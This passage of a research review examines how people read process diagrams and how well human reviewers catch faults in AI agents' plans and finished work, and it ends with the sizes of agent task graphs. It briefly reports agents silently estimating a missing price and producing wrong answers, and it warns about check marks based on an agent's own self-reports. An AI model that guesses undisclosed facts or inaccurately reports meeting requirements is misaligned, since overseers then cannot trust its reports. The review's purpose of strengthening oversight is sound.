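Mendling, Strembeck and Recker (2012) ran four experiments on how people understand control flow, meaning the order and branching of tasks. People understood it less well when the tasks had meaningful labels than when they had letters. Mendling and Strembeck had already compared letters with labels such as "check credit limit" in a 2008 online survey, and concluded that a diagram's content affects understanding, as do its shape and the reader. Meaningful labels probably make control flow harder to understand because reading words uses some of the working memory people need to follow the arcs.

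A smaller experiment found that word labels slowed readers down. In *Findings from an Experiment on Flow Direction of Business Process Models*, Figl and Strembeck gave 44 students two BPMN diagrams with eight questions about each. Half of the students saw tasks with names such as "control drinking water quality", and the other half saw letters. The students who saw words took an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds per diagram, 39% longer than the 4 minutes 2 seconds for those who saw letters. Accuracy hardly differed (p = 0.60), but groups of 22 are too small to rule out a modest loss.

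This matters because many experiments on the shape of diagrams, including the restructuring experiment by Dumas and colleagues, used letters as labels. Letters keep people from guessing answers from the content, but people reading a real plan of the same shape will probably be slower and may make more mistakes. A size limit based on experiments with letters may therefore be too high.

Guessing from the content can also mislead a reviewer. If an agent has scheduled a payment before the budget check, a reviewer who assumes the usual order could miss the fault. An experiment could test this by using diagrams whose order contradicts common sense, but the experiments described here did not.

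Reviewers can concentrate on what the tasks do if a program answers questions about order. Replacing the labels with letters would be a worse solution, because reviewers can't notice a missing approval among tasks named A to K.

### Flow direction

Psychologists use the term intrinsic load for the load that comes from the process itself and from the question the reader has to answer. A designer can't do much about that load. Layout affects extraneous load, which Figl points out can be reduced by changing the presentation without changing the process.

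BPMN diagrams usually run from left to right and EPCs from top to bottom. The BPMN standard recommends choosing one of these two directions. Figl and Strembeck tested both directions and their opposites, giving each student diagrams that ran in only one of the four.

| Direction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Left to right | 92% |
| Bottom to top | 86% |
| Top to bottom | 84% |
| Right to left | 79% |

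The differences were not significant, but the experiment had only four to six students for each combination of direction and label type. Figl and Strembeck calculated that they would need about 270 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and describe the experiment as a pilot. The thesis *Investigating the Flow Direction in Business Process Models* compared the same four directions in an eye-tracking study with 28 participants and also found no significant difference. With samples this small, the 13-point gap between the best and worst directions could be real or due to chance.

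Figl and Strembeck also describe older research in which direction did matter. People using flowcharts were fastest and made the fewest errors when the charts ran from left to right, and did worst when they ran from right to left. In an eye-tracking study by Winn, people given reversed diagrams began by searching the upper left, which held little useful information, but had stopped doing so after four trials. An unfamiliar direction may therefore slow readers at first but very little later, which is a good reason for a review tool to use the same direction for every graph.

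In an eye-tracking study of data models by Nordbotten and Crosby, about 60% of participants read from left to right and top to bottom, while the others started in the center and looked around from there. Data models have no arrows to suggest a reading direction, so the share may differ for task graphs. It is still worth marking the first task clearly instead of relying on its position.

Left to right is the sensible default, although Figl and Strembeck suggest that it might make readers overlook an arc leading back to an earlier task, because people reading in their usual direction are less likely to look back. This is only a conjecture, but readers do tend to miss loops.

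Long graphs often change direction to fit on a page. An online experiment compared left-to-right, zigzag and "banana" layouts of two processes. The zigzag and banana layouts seemed somewhat harder to understand, but the difference was not significant.

*Detection and Quantification of Flow Consistency in Business Process Models* (Burattin, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) presents three metrics for such changes of direction. Two find the most common direction among the arcs and calculate how closely the others follow it. The third checks whether the positions of two tasks match their order. By a simple count, 13 of the 15 arcs in the expense diagram (87%) point right, and the other two belong to the correction loop. A program can always bring a task graph without cycles to 100% by placing each task to the right of everything it waits for, so the reader knows that no arrow leads back.

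### Crossings, bends and color

The best evidence on layout comes from an online experiment with 333 students and 197 practitioners. They read five BPMN diagrams, with letters as task labels, and answered six yes/no questions about each. The researchers drew every diagram in a good and a bad layout. Each participant alternated between good and bad layouts and never saw both versions of the same diagram. The table shows how the layouts differed.

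| Feature | Good layout | Bad layout |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings between arcs | 0 | 4–23 |
| Bends in arcs | 29–61 | 89–119 |
| Breaks in symmetry | 3 in all five diagrams together | 6–14 |
| Related elements placed apart | 3–7 | 10–32 |
| Arcs against the reading direction | 3–9 | 13–25 |

(The published description says that the arcs in the last row point to the right. It presumably means the opposite, since it recommends that arcs point to the right.)

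People answered more questions correctly with the good layout for four of the five diagrams, and they were significantly faster for all five. The two layouts had the same tasks and arcs in different positions, so the difference in understanding came from the layout. The experiment can't show how much each layout feature contributed, since the bad layouts were worse in every respect.

The researchers highlighted the tasks that each question was about, so participants hardly had to search for them. A reviewer usually has to find the relevant tasks first, and a bad layout probably slows that down too. But the bad layouts were deliberately messy, and a modern layout program would rarely produce anything similar. Improving an already tidy graph is likely to help less.

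Whether arcs cross sometimes depends only on the order in which a program stacks parallel tasks. In the supplier plan with the early budget check, "Get prices" leads to both "Compare offers" and "Check budget". If the program puts "Get prices" between "Get reviews" and "Get delivery times", its path through the budget check has to cross another arc, but no arcs have to cross if it is above or below both.

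When Burattin and colleagues asked 22 students to compare pairs of diagrams, the students mentioned many of the same features, including crossings, bends, long arcs, alignment, symmetry and changes of direction. They also disliked text on arcs when they couldn't tell which arc it belonged to. Labels such as "prices only" should therefore be close to their arrow and away from any crossing. The students described what they noticed but did not take a comprehension test.

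Burattin and colleagues showed these diagrams in black and white because they expected color to distract from less noticeable features. In an experiment by Reijers and colleagues (2011), giving each split and its matching join the same color helped novices but not experts. A task graph without visible connectors has no such pairs, so a review tool could instead use color to draw attention to tasks that spend money, delete data or contact someone outside the company. Color should have only one meaning per graph, because a reader who sees separate colors for status, agent and risk has to learn a code before reading the plan.

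Eye tracking may eventually show which cues work and why. In two studies, Petrusel, Mendling and Reijers found that measures of how people look at a diagram explain their comprehension scores well.

### Which readers do better

The experiment with 530 people also tested which readers do well. Before seeing the diagrams, they took a seven-question test of modeling concepts and described their experience. The researchers condensed this information into five characteristics.

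| Characteristic | What it measures | Diagrams for which it predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | score on the modeling test | 5 of 5 |
| Familiarity | how well people say they know BPMN | 5 of 5 |
| Intensity | diagrams read and created in the past year | 4 of 5 |
| Education | days of training and self-study in the past year | 0 of 5 |
| Duration | years since they started modeling | 0 of 5 |

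Students and practitioners did not differ significantly in accuracy on any diagram. Practitioners had more experience and scored somewhat higher on the knowledge test, but students rated themselves as more familiar with BPMN. Students were significantly faster on four of the five diagrams. The researchers suggest that students are more used to solving problems because they regularly take exams.

Training may still be useful despite these results. The question covered only the past year, so someone who took a thorough course three years ago would count as untrained. The analysis also included knowledge and education together. If training works by increasing knowledge, comparing people with the same knowledge hides its benefit.

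The result for familiarity can be reconciled with the four experiments by Hermann and colleagues, in which self-reports did not adequately predict performance. With 530 people, even a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, although it explains less than 1% of the differences between people. A self-rating can therefore be related to scores in a large group and still be a poor way to choose an individual reviewer. Burton-Jones and Meso even found that postgraduates who reported more experience with UML, a notation for software design, did worse on comprehension and problem-solving tasks.

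The participants were also an unusual group. They volunteered for a test of their BPMN skills, and only 35% of those who started it finished. The researchers excluded 42 people who got fewer than two of the seven knowledge questions right. The results therefore apply to people who already know something about process diagrams, not to a manager seeing one for the first time.

Knowing a particular notation may matter less than understanding the concepts behind it. The students in Recker and Dreiling's experiment knew only EPC, but they did about as well with BPMN on closed questions. A reviewer who understands sequences, choices and parallel work probably needs only a short legend to read an unfamiliar notation.

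### How readers compare with diagrams

Knowledge had by far the largest effect on accuracy in Figl and Strembeck's pilot. Its partial eta squared was 0.43, which means it accounted for 43% of the variation in scores that flow direction and labels left unexplained. By a common rule of thumb, 0.14 or more is a large effect, though the estimate is uncertain because the sample was small. Knowledge had no effect on how long people took, so a reviewer's speed is a poor guide to how well they understand a graph.

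Reijers and Mendling also found that differences between readers seemed to matter more than differences between diagrams, and scores in the 73-student experiment varied between universities. But whether the reader matters more depends on what a study compares. The table below puts several results from this and earlier sections on the same scale.

| What differed | Experiment | Correct answers | Gap in points |
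|---|---|---|---|
| More or less modeling knowledge, loops | Figl and Laue | 78% or 54% | 24 |
| More or less modeling knowledge, AND blocks | Figl and Laue | 82% or 72% | 10 |
| More or less modeling knowledge, sequences | Figl and Laue | 87% or 81% | 6 |
| Distance of 1 or 5, readers with more knowledge | Figl and Laue | 91% or 71% | 20 |
| Two tasks in the same module or different ones | Schreiber and colleagues | 98% or 74% | 24 |
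| Left to right or right to left | Figl and Strembeck | 92% or 79% | 13 (not significant) |
| Structured or unstructured version | Dumas and colleagues | 74% or 72% | 2 (not significant) |

These experiments used different diagrams and questions, so only large differences between the gaps are meaningful. Knowledge made the most difference for loops, which an agent's task graph usually doesn't have. Expertise in process modeling therefore probably matters less for reviewing a plain task graph than for reviewing a full process diagram.

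Knowledgeable readers also had more trouble when related tasks were far apart, so choosing better reviewers doesn't remove the need to keep those tasks together or have a program trace the distant dependencies.

The effect of knowing the subject is harder to assess, because experiments that label tasks with letters deliberately remove that knowledge, so they can't show how much an accountant's experience helps in reviewing a payment process. But some faults, such as the missing manager's approval in the expense example, are visible only to someone who knows the company's rules. When a company chooses someone to review an agent's plan, it should usually put that knowledge ahead of experience with diagrams, because software can work out the order of the tasks but can't apply rules that nobody gave it.

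If the graph contains loops or complicated choices, someone who reads such diagrams well should review it too. A few questions about a sample graph identify that person better than job titles, years of experience or certificates. The questions should cover a loop and two tasks that are far apart, since almost anyone can answer questions about neighboring tasks in a sequence.

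## What happens when people review an agent's work

A reviewer who knows the company's rules can notice a missing approval but may still overlook it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how often people miss faults in an agent's plan or finished work. Two of the groups tested graphs, and their results seem to conflict.

### Adding a graph to the chat

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested graphs of work that an agent had already finished. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns the record of the agent's actions into a graph. Each node is a step, such as reading a file or classifying a customer review, and each arc shows that one step used another's output. Reviewers can open a step to see its inputs, outputs and settings, and can rerun it.

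Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week took part. In each session, they read a workplace scenario and the agent's instructions, watched a replay of the agent's work, and judged whether it had completed the task. In 23 sessions, they had only a chat window with the instructions, a progress checklist and the results. In the other 23, they also had the graph. Everyone tried both versions.

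People understood the work better with the graph. They answered 82% of the questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it, and recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78%. They also judged the outcome correctly in 15 sessions with the graph and 7 without it. After accounting for differences between people and tasks in a statistical model, the odds of a correct judgment were about 14 times as high with the graph. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 105, so the graph probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

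The benefit varied with the type of mistake.

| What was wrong | Correct judgments, chat only | Correct judgments, chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant news articles. | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a third spreadsheet page, for non-fiction books. | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing customer reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones. | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
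| The agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a European location. | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first two mistakes changed the shape of the graph. One participant saw branches leading to two spreadsheet pages and concluded, "There should be a third branch." The third mistake was visible as a missing arc, but most people overlooked it. The fictional location did not change the graph's shape, because the agent had a step for evaluating applicants but got the answer wrong. Half of the overall gain came from the news articles alone. With five or six people per group, one person changes the result by at least 17 percentage points.

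Wu and colleagues also watched screen recordings to see how people checked the work. In 23 sessions, people compared sources, such as the instructions and the finished spreadsheet, and 17 of their judgments were correct. In the other 23 sessions, only 5 were correct. People were wrong in both of the sessions where they looked only at the graph. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to compare sources. The pattern still suggests that a graph works best when people check it against other evidence.

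Every piece of work people judged in these sessions contained a mistake, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether a graph also leads people to reject good work. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because most of the people who found the mistakes with the articles and books said the graph had helped them notice.

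The graphs were also more reliable than those from a new tool might be, because Wu and colleagues had refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks they used in the experiment. If a tool draws an arc that the agent didn't follow, a reviewer who trusts the graph could miss the mistake it should reveal.

### A flowchart against a list of requirements

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

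In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

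The second study therefore compared three shorter summaries of finished work:

- *Flowchart:* the agent's main actions in order, with screenshots that opened from some of the nodes.
- *Text with citations:* a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- *Requirements and assumptions:* a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the choices the agent had made on its own.

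| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

For some tasks, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium question, for example, a flowchart might show that the agent looked up the ticket and pass prices and calculated the difference. Those are the right steps, but the flowchart would look the same if one of the prices were a guess. A list of assumptions can include the guess. It can also show that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington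 State, which only two people noticed in the first study.

The list may also have done better because people spent more time with it. They consulted the agent's full record eight times when they had the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text. Some did so because they found the list confusing without the order of events. This extra reading may have helped them find mistakes, but it also means the list didn't replace the record.

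### Why the two results differ

An arc in Trace2Flow means that one step used another's output, while an arc in the flowchart shows only which action came next. When the agent read the old customer reviews and then ignored them, Trace2Flow's graph was missing an arc. A flowchart of the same work could have shown "Read old reviews" directly before "Add new reviews", and nothing would have looked wrong. Trace2Flow's nodes also let people inspect a step's exact input and output and rerun the step. The flowchart's nodes opened highlighted screenshots, which people had to interpret themselves.

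The mistakes also differed. Two of the four in Trace2Flow concerned where information should go, which a graph shows well. The browser agent answered factual questions, so its mistakes could easily be inside a step, such as using the wrong price or overlooking a condition on a web page. In the one Trace2Flow task of this kind, the CV with the fictional location, the graph led to only one more correct judgment.

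The studies also compared their graphs with different alternatives. Wu and colleagues compared a chat window with the same chat window plus a graph. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart with two other summaries, and the full record was available with all three. They had no group without a summary, so their result doesn't show that the flowchart made reviewing worse. A graph could be better than a chat window alone and still be worse than a list of requirements.

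The flowchart result is less certain because each type of summary had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The flowchart may have had the harder questions. The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to 9 correct judgments out of 23 for the flowchart and 15 out of 23 for the list, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance even if the questions had been equally hard. Wu and colleagues avoided the difference in questions by using every task both with and without the graph, but their sample was hardly larger.

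By coincidence, people using the best display in each study correctly judged 15 of 23 pieces of faulty work, which means they misjudged about a third.

### Faster reviews, but no more mistakes found

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each item had a short explanation and linked to the relevant text and screenshots in the agent's full record. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the answer contradicted the requirement.

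Twelve new participants used both this interface and a copy of the original display. They judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. This time, the researchers balanced the tasks across the two versions. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers report.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
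| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the whole increase came from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display. The new interface did not help them catch more mistakes. They found mistakes about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people, that difference could also be due to chance.

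The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a manager could have used low confidence as a reason to ask for a second opinion. With the new interface, people were equally confident in both cases, which removed that warning sign. The confidence interval for the increase starts at about zero, so a larger study would need to confirm it.

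Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had created the marks by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a check mark. A review tool that gets its check marks from the agent could have the same problem. It would be safer to show a check mark only after a separate program or a person has verified the requirement, and to leave the other boxes empty.

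Participants could also use the web, and many answered the questions themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. People would probably put in less effort in everyday use, as several participants said.

### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

Checking a plan in advance can prevent a mistake rather than just reveal it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent wrote numbered step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, then carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

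Three plans were good and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct judgments among the four groups. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when nobody could intervene.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Correct judgments of the plan | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
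| Two currency trades | Both trades were in one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. | 11–27% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | No step looked up the full card number. | 11–21% | 78% |
| TV repair | The last step matched none of the agent's possible actions. | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarms | none | 80–97% | 95% |
| Flights | none | 82–90% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | none | 75–85% | 6% |

On average, participants judged half of the plans correctly, the same as if they had trusted every plan without reading it. One participant admitted they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

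However, the scores are partly unfair to the participants, because He et al. asked whether the plan would lead to a correct result but scored the answers by the plan's quality. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan was marked wrong, although the agent usually completed that payment correctly. In the currency trades, which are a better test because the unedited plan never worked, most participants still trusted the plan.

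A reviewer who judged that plan by common sense could easily miss its flaw. The plan mentioned both trades, in a sensible order and with the right amounts. To see the problem, a reviewer had to remember from the tutorial that the agent could take only one action per step. A program could easily check such a rule, so it makes little sense to rely on people for it.

Letting people edit the plans did not help overall. In the two groups that could edit, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the agent then completed both trades in 10% and 13% of cases. But people also changed plans that had been perfect. The average quality of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent succeeded with it less often. A review tool should therefore check an edited plan as it would check a new one from the agent.

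Approving individual actions worked better for the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. More than three quarters of the trips still went wrong, even though someone had approved every action.

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. People's willingness to trust a tidy plan may have changed less. Better agents could even make mistakes harder to catch, because reviewers who rarely see one have less reason to look.

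### Prompts that make reviewers question a plan

Reviewers might find more faults if they had to think about a plan before approving it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that also affected the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

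After a first look, participants worked with one of four versions:

- *No prompt:* they clicked a button to continue.
- *Assumptions:* they chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed when it planned that step.
- *What if:* they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both:* they answered the question about assumptions and then the what-if question.

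They then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether they had found the error or had correctly found none.

The group that considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and the what-if group accepted the most. That difference was significant (p = 0.008), but no group differed significantly from the one without a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that thinking about assumptions reduces overreliance, but their direct comparisons show only that it works better than the what-if question.

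A second analysis, which accounts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. In it, the assumptions group had only 0.45 times the odds of giving accurate feedback as the group without a prompt (p = 0.002). The order of all four groups is reversed, and so is the effect of the tasks, with people appearing to do better on plans with errors than on plans without them. The analysis may have accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, it would support the assumptions question, but until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for adding any prompt.

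Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but it didn't lead to significantly better feedback than either question alone. Ratings of a review tool, like ratings of how easy a diagram is to understand, are a poor substitute for counting the faults people find.

In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people review plans and drafts. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it. Both types of question led people to steps they had skipped. If a tool shows a graph next to a finished result, many reviewers may never study the graph unless the process requires it.

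### When people should check

Wu and colleagues describe research by Zhou and colleagues on how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Frequent requests interrupt the work and take effort to answer. If the agent asks only at the end, mistakes can build up and take a lot of time and effort to correct.

A task graph can help find a compromise, because it shows which work depends on each result. In the supplier plan with the early budget check, if the agent starts with the wrong list of suppliers and nobody notices until the end, it must repeat all 23 minutes of work. If someone checks the list as soon as it is ready, the agent repeats only the two minutes it took to make. Correcting a mistake in the delivery times at the end takes eight minutes, because only the comparison and the recommendation depend on them. The list of suppliers is therefore the better place for an early check. Payments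 and messages need approval in advance, even when little depends on them, because the agent can't take them back.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices the mistake, which is far from certain, as the trip to Japan shows. An extra check that people approve out of habit takes time and may give everyone a false sense of security. A few checks with specific questions, such as "Are these the suppliers you want to compare?", are probably more useful than a general request to approve every step.

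Much of the checking happens after the work is done. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which software developers rarely monitored their coding agents in real time and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. The participants who tried Magentic-UI also wanted to do other things while it worked. Reviewers who return later need a better record than raw logs. Sheng and colleagues found that developers had trouble diagnosing problems from long logs, so they built a system that shows the overall plan first and the individual actions on request. Another recent system, AgentTrails, draws a graph of how an agent's actions and data are connected. These designs are sensible, but reviewers can't judge from a clear record alone whether the agent should have acted as it did.

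### Understanding a plan and noticing that it is wrong

In the Trace2Flow experiments, people using the graph answered 82% of the questions about the process correctly but judged only 65% of the outcomes correctly. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one kind of question may be harder than the other. But the individual tasks leave little doubt that understanding the process isn't enough to judge the outcome. For example, a reviewer could accurately describe every step of the job-applicant process and still believe that the fictional place was in Europe.

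A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result because good and bad work often share the same process. Suppose the agent in the supplier plan uses a price without sales tax for one supplier and prices with tax for the others. It still finds suppliers, gets prices, compares offers and checks the budget. The reviewer may understand the graph perfectly and see nothing out of order. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to check the graph against something outside it, such as the supplier's website or the company's rule for comparing prices.

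Drawing the graph more clearly would do little to reveal this mistake. A tidy graph could even do harm by making the work look more trustworthy, though none of these studies compared tidy and messy graphs.

The most promising approach for an agent's task graph is to combine it with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement could point to the task meant to meet it. If the company requires a manager's approval and no task provides it, the reviewer would see a requirement without a task. The assumption about sales tax could appear at "Get prices", with a link to the source. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest future research on adding assumptions to a flowchart. There is reason to test the combination before relying on it, because in their third study, linking requirements to the agent's record made people more confident without helping them find more mistakes.

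The requirements should also come from the person who gave the agent the task, or at least from someone other than the agent. An agent that misunderstood the request may write requirements that reflect the same misunderstanding. In the Trace2Flow task with the news articles, the instructions were wrong, and a checklist based on them would have repeated the mistake. Participants could find the mistake because they had a separate description of what the office wanted.

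### None of the studies varied the size of the graph

None of these experiments compared a small graph with a large one, or a structured graph with an unstructured one. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept their tasks compact, adapting workflows whose longest path had between five and ten steps. In the writing experiment, every plan had six steps except one with four. That plan belonged to a warm-up task without an error, so the results don't show whether people find more faults in shorter plans.

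He et al. came closest to testing whether people miss more faults in complicated plans, because they chose three simple and three complex tasks. They measured complexity by the number of different actions and details in a task, not by the length of the plan. In the simple task with a flawed plan, 11% to 27% of people recognized the problem, compared with 11% to 21% and 3% to 10% in the two complex tasks with flawed plans. These figures would fit the idea, but each plan also had a different flaw. A superfluous step at the end of the TV repair plan may be harder to recognize as a problem than two trades in one step, whatever the length of the plan.

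## Setting and testing a limit for an agent's task graph

No study of people reviewing agents has varied the size of the graph, so a company that wants a limit must borrow one from the older research on process diagrams or measure its own. Borrowing makes sense only if reviewers of task graphs have the same difficulties as readers of process diagrams.

### Do the older limits carry over?

The main reason to think so is that following lines through a crowded drawing is hard whatever the shapes mean. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people with a computer science background 42 plain networks of 25 to 175 nodes and asked them to count the nodes on the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. The networks had no connectors, tasks or rules to interpret. Even so, more than half of the answers were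 wrong or "unsure" once a network had 100 nodes with two links per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six.

Tracing paths can therefore overwhelm people even when a graph has no process logic, and this happens at smaller sizes in denser graphs. The exact numbers don't transfer to task graphs, and people can probably trace dependencies in task graphs somewhat larger than these networks. The supplier plan with the early budget check has only about 1.2 arcs per node, and its arrows all point one way. A reviewer can also confirm that a payment waits for an approval by finding any path between them, not necessarily the shortest. There is little else to compare with, because researchers rarely test such limits directly. The survey *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018) reports that most experiments stay within sizes that their designers assume to be readable.

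A skeptic could reply that a task graph is much easier to understand than a process diagram. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents' dependency graphs typically have no cycles, so that the agent can't get stuck in an endless loop. If a graph also has no choices, a single path from A to B proves that A comes first. Such a graph also lacks the loops and combined structures that caused the most mistakes in Figl and Laue's experiment. A limit based on diagrams that contain them could be far too strict for a plain task graph.

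Other differences suggest that the older limits are too generous. Employees can get to know a process diagram that their company uses for years, but a reviewer usually sees a task graph once. The graph may also change after the reviewer approves it. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, warn that if the agent changes the graph during a run, earlier checks may no longer hold unless someone repeats them.

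Above all, a single node or arc can hold a long instruction. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), any subtask can lead to any other, and each transition has a written condition of 7 to 33 words. A graph of nine subtasks would have 72 conditions totaling up to about 2,400 words, yet it would pass any of the older size limits.

Some agents' graphs also contain choices and loops. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes common patterns in the workflows that its model Claude writes for groups of agents. In one, an agent classifies a task and chooses which agents should handle it. In another, the workflow keeps starting agents until they find nothing new.

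The older limits are therefore a reasonable guide to how many dependencies a person can follow, and probably a cautious one for a graph without choices or loops. They don't account for the text inside the nodes or for later changes to the graph, so a review also needs a limit on how much text a person has to read and a rule for when to review the graph again.

### How large agents' graphs are

Wu and colleagues measured 10,803 public templates from n8n, a platform for building automated workflows by connecting steps on a canvas. The median template has 17 nodes, and half have between 12 and 25. The median longest path has 8 steps. 17% of templates are purely sequential, and 24% contain at least one cycle. About three quarters have fewer than 31 nodes, so most would pass even the stricter of the older limits.

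The median of 12 arcs is puzzling, though, because connecting 17 nodes takes at least 16. The two medians could describe different templates, but the median template also averages only 1.4 connections per node, and three quarters of the templates average 1.6 or less. Any connected graph with six or more nodes averages more than 1.6, so at least half of the templates must contain nodes that aren't connected to the rest.

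Wu and colleagues don't explain which nodes they counted, and the ratio of arcs to nodes depends heavily on which nodes and arcs are counted. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analyzed 6,003 n8n templates that use language models. Of the 142,181 nodes in these templates, 37,438 (26%) do no work, and many of these are sticky notes that explain the workflow. Another 21,228 nodes only configure an AI step, for example by specifying its model, and have their own kind of arc.

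| Nodes counted | Arcs counted | Arcs per node |
|---|---|---|
| All, including notes | Order of the steps only | 0.59 |
| All, including notes | Order and AI settings | 0.73 |
| All except notes and other inactive nodes | Order of the steps only | 0.80 |
| All except notes and other inactive nodes | Order and AI settings | 0.99 |
| Main workflow only | Order of the steps only | 1.00 |

Wu and colleagues report medians of 12 arcs and 17 nodes, a ratio of 0.71, which is closest to the ratio obtained when notes are counted as nodes. If 26% of the 17 nodes are notes, 12 or 13 working nodes remain, and 12 arcs are enough to connect them. The most likely explanation is therefore that the median of 17 includes notes, though the two studies used different samples. The typical template would then be even smaller than it appears.

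Graphs in research on agents are often smaller still. The 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote to test their checking program had an average of 8.2 nodes. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model designed a graph of agents for each puzzle in a series and never used more than nine nodes. By contrast, *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses generated task graphs with up to 1,000 subtasks to test how well models plan work for several agents.

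Commercial systems can also run large jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says Claude Code can run tens to hundreds of agents in parallel in one session. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes up to 100 agents making up to 1,500 tool calls on one task.

| Source | What the number counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | nodes in an n8n template, probably including notes | median 17 |
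| Tang and colleagues | nodes in the main workflow of an n8n template | average 13.9 |
| Xavier and colleagues | steps in a workflow written for testing | 5–12 |
| *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | subtasks | about 3–9 |
| *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* | agents working on one puzzle | 2–9 |
| Ren and colleagues | subtasks in a generated graph | 10–1,000 |
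| Anthropic | parallel agents in one session | tens to hundreds |
| Moonshot AI | agents working on one task | up to 100 |

A reviewer is unlikely to see hundreds of agents as hundreds of nodes. According to Anthropic's documentation, before a workflow starts in Claude Code's command-line version, the approval prompt lists the planned phases and offers the full script as an option. A plan for 200 agents might appear as four phases. A limit on visible nodes would not restrict that plan, so a useful limit also has to cover the work behind each visible item.

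Larger plans also tend to contain more mistakes. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, a model assigned subtasks to agents and had to arrange a transfer whenever one agent needed another's result. With 10 subtasks, the nine models' averages ranged from 0 to 0.4 missing transfers per plan. With 100 subtasks, they ranged from 0.1 to 22.7. Claude Opus 4.8 included 98% of the necessary transfers with 500 subtasks but only 44% with 1,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included all of them at both sizes. Software can find these omissions by comparing the plan with the graph, so a person shouldn't have to look for them.

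### From an agent's plan to a reviewable graph

The following procedure prepares a graph for review.

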